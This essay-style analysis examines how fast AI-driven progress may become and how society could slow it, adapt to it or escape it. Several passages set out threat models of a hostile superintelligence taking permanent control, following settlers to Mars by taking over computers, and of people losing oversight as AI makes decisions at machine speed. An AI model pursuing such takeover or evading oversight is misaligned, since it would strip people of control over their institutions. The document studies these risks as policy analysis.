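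### Preparing institutions early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the strain on institutions by compressing the last century's events into ten years. In this scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

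One response is to leave such problems to a friendly superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find more easily. But treaties and new institutions take years to set up, and some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with all the world's power and resources, and that it values a share by its square root, so each additional gain matters less. A guaranteed fifth is then worth about 0.45 to it, while the gamble is worth only 0.2. The country should accept the guarantee now, because once another country has won, the winner has no reason to offer one.

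Their list of preparations includes giving civil servants access to the best models and training in how to use them. Governments could also agree on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that they don't keep waiting because change is gradual. The list also includes slowing the explosion and, surprisingly, starting it earlier, which could make its fastest period less extreme. If developers use up the easy software improvements now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research. This might work, but it gives up preparation time for an uncertain benefit.

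Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes more immediate measures. Wage insurance would pay workers the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives would encourage employers to keep their staff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments would need to provide long-term income support. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process, so he wants regulators to decide now what evidence from AI simulations they would accept. Regulators could then use the new methods as soon as these work. He also proposes a power to block dangerous models after independent testing. This is a form of control, so he evidently thinks control and adaptation can be combined.

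Such measures differ in how much of the present system they try to keep. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between two views of resilience, as preserving a system or as transforming it. Wage insurance helps people stay in a labour market much like today's. The experts in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) call for radical change across institutions. That would do more than wage insurance if AI transforms work, but it would take longer.

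### Changing people

The most ambitious form of adaptation is enhancement, which means altering people so they can keep up. Vernor Vinge, who expected superhuman machines, thought people might also reach superhuman intelligence through closer links with computers. Buterin sees merging with AI as a long-term possibility, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals directly between the brain and a machine. A person connected this closely could guide each step of the machine's work and would have less reason to leave the planning to it.

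A faster connection may not make people much faster, however. Suppose an official takes eight hours to make a decision, spending one hour reading and typing and seven thinking and consulting colleagues. A perfect interface would save only the hour of reading and typing. To save the rest, the machine would have to do the thinking as well, and the person might then contribute very little.

Enhancement would also probably arrive late. Brain implants need medical trials, and genetic changes to embryos would affect decisions only after the children had grown up. Enhancement could also make societies less adaptable. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a religious believer who uses it to make his faith almost impossible to change, and then to alter his children's beliefs.

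### Harms that allow no second try

No remedy would help after human extinction, so avoidance and defence would have to be almost perfect. If defences stopped 99.9% of attempts, and attackers made a hundred independent attempts a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving ten years. With the same defences and one attempt a year, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a century. The need to keep attempts rare is a reason to restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities, even if defences are good.

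Biology is the most worrying case of misuse. Amodei thinks attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders, and that a catastrophe could be much worse than one in computer security. A virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and deliver it dose by dose. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about biological weapons is already online, and that restricting access to dangerous materials works equally well against attackers who use AI. They are right that restricting access helps, but an AI that guides a novice through the laboratory work could still enable more people to attempt an attack.

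Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same protections to help against a hostile AI, since secure computers resist intruders of every kind. Toner is less confident. She sees adaptation buffers as a variation on how people have always dealt with dangerous tools in the wrong hands, and points out that nobody has experience with machines more capable than humans.

### Whether AI speeds up defence enough

The usual reply to these worries is that AI makes defenders faster too. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which found security problems more effectively after adding language models to its tools for testing open-source software. They argue that defenders can examine their own systems methodically and fix flaws before attackers find them.

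Finding a flaw is only part of the job, though. Suppose a software company publishes a repair. Attackers need 40 days to study it and work out how to exploit the flaw, while a hospital needs 60 days to test and install it, so the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the hospital still takes 60, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, however quickly AI helped the company write the repair. If the hospital also cuts its time to five days, it is exposed for only four.

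This supports Kapoor and colleagues' claim that institutions are the bottleneck. AI can greatly strengthen defence, but only if organisations change how they work. The quickest way for the hospital to change is to let an AI system test and install repairs without waiting for approval.

### Handing decisions to machines

If a whole society adapted in this way, people could lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or an AI plotting to seize power. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose much of their income and their influence as customers. A government that relied on taxes from AI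 companies would also have less reason to respond to its citizens.

Competition drives the process because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not. The winners can then spend their wealth on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

Bernardi and colleagues had already listed loss of control to AI decision-makers among the risks to which society must adapt. They suggested audits and compulsory human oversight for high-stakes decisions. But it is hard for people to oversee decisions made at machine speed. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case can check 48 in an eight-hour day, which is fewer than one in two hundred if an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day. People can therefore keep real control over only a few important decisions, because trying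 to cover many would make their control superficial.

The outcome is not certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Voters who notice their influence shrinking could tax AI companies, take shares in them or restrict automation. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since even they still depend on human workers and officials. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives.

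### How much time adaptation needs

Dividing the debate into camps overstates how strongly supporters of adaptation oppose slowing down. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

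To see why pace matters, suppose one new dangerous capability reaches the frontier each year, spreads after a two-year buffer, and takes four years to defend against. Society is then exposed to each danger for two years, so it faces two undefended dangers at any time. The table shows what happens when the pace changes.

| Pace of AI | New dangers per year | Buffer | Time to build a defence | Undefended dangers at any time |
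|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 |
| Doubled | 2 | 1 year | 4 years | 6 |
| Doubled, with AI-aided defence | 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 2 |
| Halved | 0.5 | 4 years | 4 years | 0 |

Doubling the pace triples the exposure, because dangers arrive more often and each buffer is shorter. If AI also makes building defences twice as fast, exposure only returns to its original level. Halving the pace eliminates the exposure, assuming that defences take no longer to build. Real dangers vary far more than this, and some may have no adequate defence. But where a defence is possible, society can adapt without stopping AI, as long as the buffer is at least as long as the time it takes to build and install the defence.

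## Migration as an alternative

When its surroundings change, a species can adapt, move or die out. A review summarised by the US Geological Survey found that adapting in place also played a key role in how plants and animals responded to past changes in climate, although the present change may be too fast for many species to adapt. Biologists had long thought that species mostly moved. The comparison with people in a knowledge explosion is only an analogy, because an animal that moves towards the pole may find the climate it had before, while people who leave need somewhere that the change will not reach.

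People who want to leave have proposed going to other planets, to refuges or separate communities on Earth, and into computers that could run a copy of a human mind.

### Settling another planet

Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, wants to build a city on Mars as insurance against disaster on Earth. In the 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, SpaceX called reliance on one planet "a single point of failure" and added that humans should not share the fate of the dinosaurs, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing* that Musk will get a billion extra shares only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars.

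Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) reports that Musk named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats to humanity in an interview with Tablet magazine. He also suggested storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, in case a new dark age destroyed it on Earth. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) notes that he has not explained how he would do this. Such an archive would protect existing knowledge but not change how fast people or machines add to it.

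*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, defends settlement against The Economist, which had dismissed the fear of extinction as "claptrap". People on one planet would survive a disaster that killed everyone on the other, and could send help after a lesser one. The long voyage would also act as a quarantine, and weapons would have to cross interplanetary space. The post puts the natural risk of extinction at no more than about one in a million per year and considers human-made dangers far more likely. A second planet protects best against disasters like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, but by this estimate they are among the least urgent.

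### Whether AI would follow

In 2012 Musk explained his plan to Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, who was visiting SpaceX. According to The New York Times, as retold by Gizmodo, Hassabis replied that the plan would work "so long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow" and destroy humanity there too. Musk was speechless, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind, hoping to influence how people developed such machines.

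The investor Peter Thiel told the story differently in June 2025. In a transcript on the blog New Savanna (2025), he says that Musk took until 2024 to absorb what Hassabis had told him. UnHerd (2025) quotes him as saying that Mars had been a political project, and that Musk came to believe "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow settlers there. Thiel was therefore talking about escape from a political culture as well as survival. His account of Musk's change of mind is second-hand, and it fits poorly with SpaceX's decision a year later to tie Musk's pay to a Martian city.

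Whether AI could follow depends partly on how it travels. The distance between Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 to 401 million kilometres, according to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. The trip takes about six months by ship, but a radio signal takes only 3 to 22 minutes. Passengers with an infection would probably fall ill on the way, whereas a hostile program could arrive by radio. *Not so dark skies* argues that so much empty space might hinder even a superintelligence. This is plausible if the superintelligence has to transport machines and factories, but less so if it can take over computers already on Mars.

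Settlers would need many such computers. Roytburg explains that they would rely on robots to build homes, grow food and make fuel, and that the AI controlling those robots would have to run on Mars because of the radio delay. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that the company acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. The settlers would therefore take AI with them. They could refuse software from Earth, but would then have to maintain and protect their own systems with far fewer engineers.

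### What a second settlement insures against

Suppose that Earth and Mars each have an independent 10% chance of failing over some period. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now add a 5% chance of a single cause that destroys both, such as a hostile superintelligence. The chance of losing everything becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%.

If each of n settlements has an independent chance p of failing, and a common cause has a chance c of destroying them all, the chance of losing everything is c + (1 − c) × p^n. Adding settlements reduces only the second term, so the risk can't fall below c.

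| Number of settlements | Chance of losing all, no common cause | Chance of losing all, 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | practically zero | 5% |

Here, the second settlement cuts the total risk by more than half. A third removes less than one percentage point, and no number of settlements can bring the risk below 5%. With two settlements, halving the common danger would reduce the total risk to about 3.5%, a much larger reduction than a third settlement would bring.

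Settling other planets offers far less protection to someone who mainly fears AI. Suppose the danger shared by all planets is 10%, Christiano's figure for an AI takeover in the coming year, and each planet's separate danger is 1%. Settling a second planet then lowers the total risk only from 10.9% to 10.0%.

The calculation also assumes that a Mars colony could survive without Earth. If the colonists would die once supply ships stopped coming, any disaster that destroyed Earth would also destroy the colony. Even if the risks to the two planets were otherwise independent, the chance of losing everything in the first example would be 10%, the same as if nobody had left.

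### Dangers that settlement could add

The political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects the claim that humanity needs colonies to survive. In *Dark Skies*, he argues that colonising space would itself create severe threats, and he wants people to hold back, perhaps for centuries. The Space Review lists six of his fears:

- wars between worlds
- asteroids that attackers steer towards Earth
- weaker treaties on nuclear and other dangerous weapons
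- a totalitarian world government that arises in response to threats from space
- new human species that are hostile to the old one
- unknown dangers from the many new groups developing technology

Deudney thinks settlement would raise c, the common danger in the calculation above. The increase needed to cancel the benefit depends on which danger people want to escape. In the first example, c would have to rise from 5% to about 14% before humanity would be safer on one planet. In the AI example, a rise from 10% to just under 11% would be enough. So even if Deudney has greatly exaggerated the risks of settlement, they could still outweigh the small protection it offers against AI.

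The Space Review replies that asteroids make poor weapons, because a large one may not pass near a given target for hundreds of years and nuclear warheads are easier to aim and hide. It also says that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. A review in The New Atlantis calls each of his arguments strong but argues that together they make almost any action, or inaction, look unacceptable.

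These are good replies, but The Space Review accepts that more settlements would mean more teams developing technologies that nobody can foresee. Each additional team raises the chance that one will take a dangerous step alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Inspectors checking an agreement to slow AI would also have to reach laboratories millions of kilometres away. Emigration could therefore make the pace harder to control for everyone who stays behind.

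### Who could go, and when

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first. He thought this might take less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* reports that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two, but can leave for Mars only every 26 months. The shorter trip makes a lunar city easier to build and supply but also less isolated, because many infections take more than two days to show symptoms.

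There are about nine opportunities to leave for Mars in twenty years. To move a million people in that time, SpaceX would have to send about 111,000 at each opportunity. If each ship carried 100 passengers, that would take more than 1,100 ships, plus those for cargo. Even then, only about one in 8,300 of the people now alive would have left, and the rest would still have to control the pace of the knowledge explosion or adapt to it.

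Becoming self-sufficient could take much longer. According to Wang (2026), SpaceX warned investors that its planned settlements rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* points out that nobody has tested whether people can have children and thrive on another planet. If settlers' bodies can't cope, they might need human enhancement. A reader of the Practical Ethics post noted that no colony in Antarctica supports itself economically, although Antarctica has breathable air and is far easier to reach.

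*The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania*, in the Deccan Herald, reports that Musk has asked whether Mars can become self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow decline ruins civilisation on Earth. Mars will probably not become self-sufficient before an AI takeover if Christiano is right that the risk of one within three years is high.

Critics also consider the plan unfair. The Nation (2025) describes Mars colonies and floating cities as ways for the very rich to secede from society. But the first settlers would face more danger than the people they left behind. Musk has said that candidates must be prepared to die (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). The criticism applies better to private bunkers, which protect their owners without exposing them to such risks.

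### Refuges and islands

A refuge on Earth would cost much less than a city on Mars, and its occupants could go outside once the danger had passed. Another reader of the Practical Ethics post remarked that even after a full nuclear war, Earth would seem like paradise compared with Mars.

Islands have already protected people from one global disaster. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and the islands recorded no influenza deaths. In neighbouring Western Samoa, officials let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of the population died. Isolation can therefore stop even a threat that travels, if people know how it travels and close the route in time.

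In 2020 the public health researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from a pandemic severe enough to threaten human survival. They put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. These countries have enough people and industry to preserve much of modern technology, but they still depend on trade. New Zealand, for example, grows far more food than it eats, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. Without those imports, farmers would struggle to run their machinery and get food to cities.

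Private bunkers depend even more on outsiders. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody points out that their owners rely on stored supplies, distant factories and hired specialists, and asks who would repair the air filters if the economy collapsed. Large stockpiles could solve this for a year or two, which might be long enough to outlast a pandemic, but a hostile superintelligence might not go away. Refuges are therefore better protection against someone who uses AI to create a virus than against an AI system that takes permanent control.

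### Communities that choose their technology

Other people stay where they are but separate themselves from parts of modern life. The Amish are the best-documented case. Each local church district has its own rules, called the Ordnung, and its members consider how a technology would affect family and community life before they accept it. Many districts forbid members to own cars but let them hire a driver. Many also keep telephones out of the home but allow neighbours to share one in a shed outside.

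There are now about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years, because they have large families and most of their children choose to join the church. They show that a community can control how fast it adopts technology, and keep doing so for generations, even while the society around it speeds up. There is no evidence this strong that a settlement on Mars could do the same.

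But the Amish still depend on that society. They sell food and furniture to outsiders, use modern hospitals and rely on the state to defend them. They also need the state's permission to live differently. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school beyond the eighth grade. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, governments no longer need workers or taxpayers. Such a government might be less willing to grant exceptions like this one.

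Refusing a technology also gives little protection from other people's use of it. In 1979 a nuclear reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, close to one of the largest Amish settlements, in Lancaster County. The Amish had refused electricity from the grid but were still exposed to the danger of generating it. A community that refused AI could preserve its skills and habits, and perhaps some of its jobs, but it could not keep out an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence.

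### Moving minds into computers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a more radical move, emulating a particular person's brain on a computer. To make an emulation, or "em", researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell processes signals, and run the model. If this worked, the em would think and behave much as the original person did. Unlike enhancement, which would alter a living person, emulation would produce a mind that people could copy, store and speed up.

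Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, the 20 minutes President Kennedy has in the compressed Cuban missile crisis would feel like two weeks to an em. Of all the kinds of migration, this one addresses the problem of pace most directly, because it gives people more time to think before events overtake them.

But ems would join the explosion and speed it up for the people who stayed behind. Hanson imagines the ems' economy doubling every month or so, with ordinary people losing nearly all their jobs and living on investments. Those people would depend on the ems for their income, while the ems would depend on whoever supplied their electricity and repaired their computers.

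Copies in several data centres would protect an em from a fire or a local war, but much less from a flaw in their shared software or from a hostile AI system that could alter or delete them. Since an em would live entirely inside computers, it might be more exposed to such an attack than a person on Earth.

Emulation also seems likely to arrive too late. Hanson assumed that it would come before other kinds of AI reached human ability, but developers have since made much faster progress by training models on text. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring map alone also does not show how each cell behaves. Advanced AI might do the remaining research quickly, but the explosion would then be under way before anyone could migrate.

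Philosophers also disagree about whether an em would be the same person as the original or only a copy who remembered that person's life. This matters because Hanson expects early scans to destroy the brain, so if the em is only a copy, the scan would kill the original.

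## Whether the growth depends on inputs that can be limited

To slow the growth of knowledge, people have to restrict something it depends on. AI progress depends on compute, algorithms, data, experiments, energy, money and people, and outsiders can see some of these much more easily than others.

| Input | What an outsider can see | How a government could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, which come from few factories and fill large buildings | Export controls, licences, caps |
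| Energy | Power plants and grid connections | Permits and grid rules |
| Money | Revenue, loans and share sales | Taxes and investment rules |
| People | Who works at each lab | Visas and employment rules |
| Data | Published and licensed material, but little of what labs generate themselves | Copyright and privacy law |
| Experiments | Little except the chips they run on | Mostly by restricting compute |
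| Algorithms | Almost nothing | Secrecy rules, or monitoring researchers |

Compute is the most promising input to limit because labs need it to train models, test ideas and run the AI systems that now do much of the research. Anthropic expects that if AI took over all of AI development, the pace would depend only on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms.

Money matters mostly because it buys chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. A lab that can pay for chips out of sales depends less on investors, so discouraging investment would slow it less than before. Limiting the number of scientists, which Merton thought could delay a discovery, also becomes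 less effective once AI systems can replace them.

### A model of the feedback loop

Whether a limit on compute would work depends on how much AI could improve using only the chips that labs already have. Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an equation that Charles Jones developed in the 1990s:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, S is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra effort brings. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make new discoveries easier, and negative if most of the easy discoveries have already been made.

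When people do the research, S grows only as fast as the number of researchers. If φ is below 1, knowledge then settles into growth at a constant rate, λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. For example, if effort grows by 4% a year, λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, knowledge grows by 6% a year. Price measured this steady kind of explosion.

Now let AI do the research. Better software gets more research out of each chip, so S is proportional to A × C, where C is compute. Putting this into the equation, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into δ, gives

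growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ + φ − 1).

With compute fixed, growth accelerates only if λ + φ exceeds 1. If the sum is 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows. The table compares two values of φ, assuming the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| λ + φ | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Time for the second doubling | 10 months | 14 months |
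| Time for the tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 5.2 years | 25 years |
| Time for all ten with half the compute | 8.7 years | 41 years |

When φ is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and A would become infinite after about 6.3 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the growth first. When φ is 0, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before.

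Halving compute multiplies the growth rate by 0.5^0.75, a cut of about 41%, whatever the value of φ. If φ is 0.5, however, growth keeps accelerating and returns to its original rate after three doublings, about 4.3 years later, so regulators would have to cut compute again to keep the pace down. If φ is 0, progress slows by itself unless labs keep adding chips, so stopping the growth of compute would gradually end the explosion.

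### When thought cannot replace experiments

The equation treats all research effort as thinking. In practice, AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and extra thinking can replace only some of these experiments.

Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so research effort is the square root of their product. Thinking is proportional to A × C, but the number of experiments is proportional to C alone. Growth with fixed compute then accelerates only if λ/2 + φ exceeds 1. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, the total is 0.875, so a process that looked explosive slows down. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, growth accelerates only if φ exceeds 1, so each advance would have to make later ones much easier.

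However, better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a lab learns to train the same model with half the compute, it can run twice as many tests on the same chips, and the original condition applies again. Labs gain this advantage only if small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models. Where they don't, labs still have to test ideas at full size, and a limit on compute is much more effective.

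### Estimates of the exponents

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson combined the two exponents into one number, r, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is how many times software performance doubles when total research effort doubles. In the model above, r equals λ/(1 − φ), so it exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does. The two cases in the table correspond to r = 1.5 and r = 0.75.

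Eth and Davidson looked at estimates of r for several kinds of software, including computer vision, and most were above 1. Davidson later used a central estimate of about 1.2, with a wide range that extends below 1. That is close to the threshold of 1, which would rise to 2 if experiments count for half of research effort and keep needing as much compute. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from periods when both the number of researchers and their compute were growing, and some of the progress may have come from the extra compute.

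Progress can accelerate even when ideas are getting harder to find, so sceptics need to show more than that. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period. On these figures, density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5. If chips could have designed their successors without any other input, progress would have accelerated even though each advance took more work than the last.

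### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its estimate of a century's progress in ten years on trends that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported in early 2025. Human research effort was growing by about 4% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year, and the supply of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, the cheaper models and the larger chip supply would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year once AI could do research.

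MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of Jones's equation to calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario begins when AI matches human researchers, and it assumes no further growth in the largest training runs and no explosion driven by software alone. Research effort in that scenario still rises ten million-fold, a thousand times the increase they estimate is required.

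That margin depends entirely on new chips. The ten million is the product of a 10,000-fold gain from better algorithms and a 1,000-fold increase in the compute available to run models. If nobody added chips after AI reached human level, the algorithms alone would only just meet the requirement, and they would probably improve more slowly because researchers could run fewer experiments. So even on this argument for an explosion, limiting compute could slow growth considerably.

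The conclusion also depends on what counts as a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fast fields could make up for slow ones, even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance at all. That may be true of an average, but many people would not regard a hundred years of progress in mathematics and computer science alone as a century of technology. They also acknowledge that larger models might bring smaller and smaller gains, but progress since they wrote has mostly been faster than they assumed.

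### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the pace. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

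The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Anthropic gives a horizon of about four minutes for its best model in March 2024. Growing from four minutes to forty hours in 32 months also means doubling every three and a half months.

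The speed of this trend is better established than the length of the tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, some of which are estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

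A horizon of a week also doesn't mean AI can replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually score them. The people who set the human times knew as little about the project as a new employee would. The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

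Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar criticism using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He measured the horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Forecasts based on METR's measure were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than in Google's. This is a strong reason not to read the chart as a forecast of when AI will run a laboratory. Even so, a 40-fold gap is only a little more than five doublings. At METR's latest rate, models would close it in about 19 months, though Naam finds that the horizon in OpenAI's work is growing much more slowly.

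An independent measure also shows faster progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until the data ended in December 2025, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1). The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with labs' greater use of reinforcement learning.

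That growth may have used up a temporary advantage. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, argues that progress will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of spending on compute. While reinforcement learning used very little compute, labs could multiply that amount many times by moving chips from other work. Once its share is large, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply. METR's November figures do not yet show a slowdown.

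### How far AI speeds up AI research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic warns that the eightfold and fourfold figures probably overstate the gain, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

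More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally faster research. METR researcher Kwa wrote a post on these figures, and one reader noted that if half an engineer's time went on other essential work, perfect coding tools could only double the engineer's useful output. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that much of it is for jobs nobody would have bothered with before. Another reader compared this to testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

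The best evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion about what caused the speedup. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the public report contains no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

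The finding surprised some forecasters. In April, Greenblatt had guessed in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that AI made engineering at the leading labs 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. He reasoned that engineering is only part of the work, that experiments need compute, and that algorithms are only part of progress.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies similar reasoning in reverse. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so for total progress to double, algorithms must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If thinking and experiments matter equally and only thinking has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas are also getting harder to find, she guesses about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve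 times, although METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample, its wording, and the difficulty people have in answering such questions accurately.

Cotra fears that the acceleration could compound, and notes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the result, if she is right, is also reassuring. If ten times as much thinking only doubles the pace, labs are already short of something that thinking can't supply, and much of it is probably compute.

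In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may just have got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI. When Epoch's index sped up in 2024, the acceleration came from OpenAI, which was then introducing reasoning models, and Anthropic's rate of progress did not change. Anthropic had a similar acceleration in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by about a factor of two. This explanation fits the public data well, and it is a serious alternative while METR's evidence remains secret. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI should speed up a second time, because it also has capable coding agents.

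None of these measurements shows what would happen if compute stopped growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, so software improved while the supply of chips was also growing. To estimate whether software alone could drive an explosion, someone would have to observe a lab that kept improving its algorithms for several years without adding chips, and no leading lab has tried this.

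### Mathematics and laboratory science

The clearest acceleration is in mathematics. In early December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the pace of the previous record, four in a year. Counterexamples, which people might expect a computer to find by searching, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

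The count cannot keep rising for long, because only 68 of the hundred problems remain. At the recent rate, they would last about a year. Future progress will depend on whether AI can find new questions as important as the old ones, and METR's tests suggest that models are weaker at this kind of judgement.

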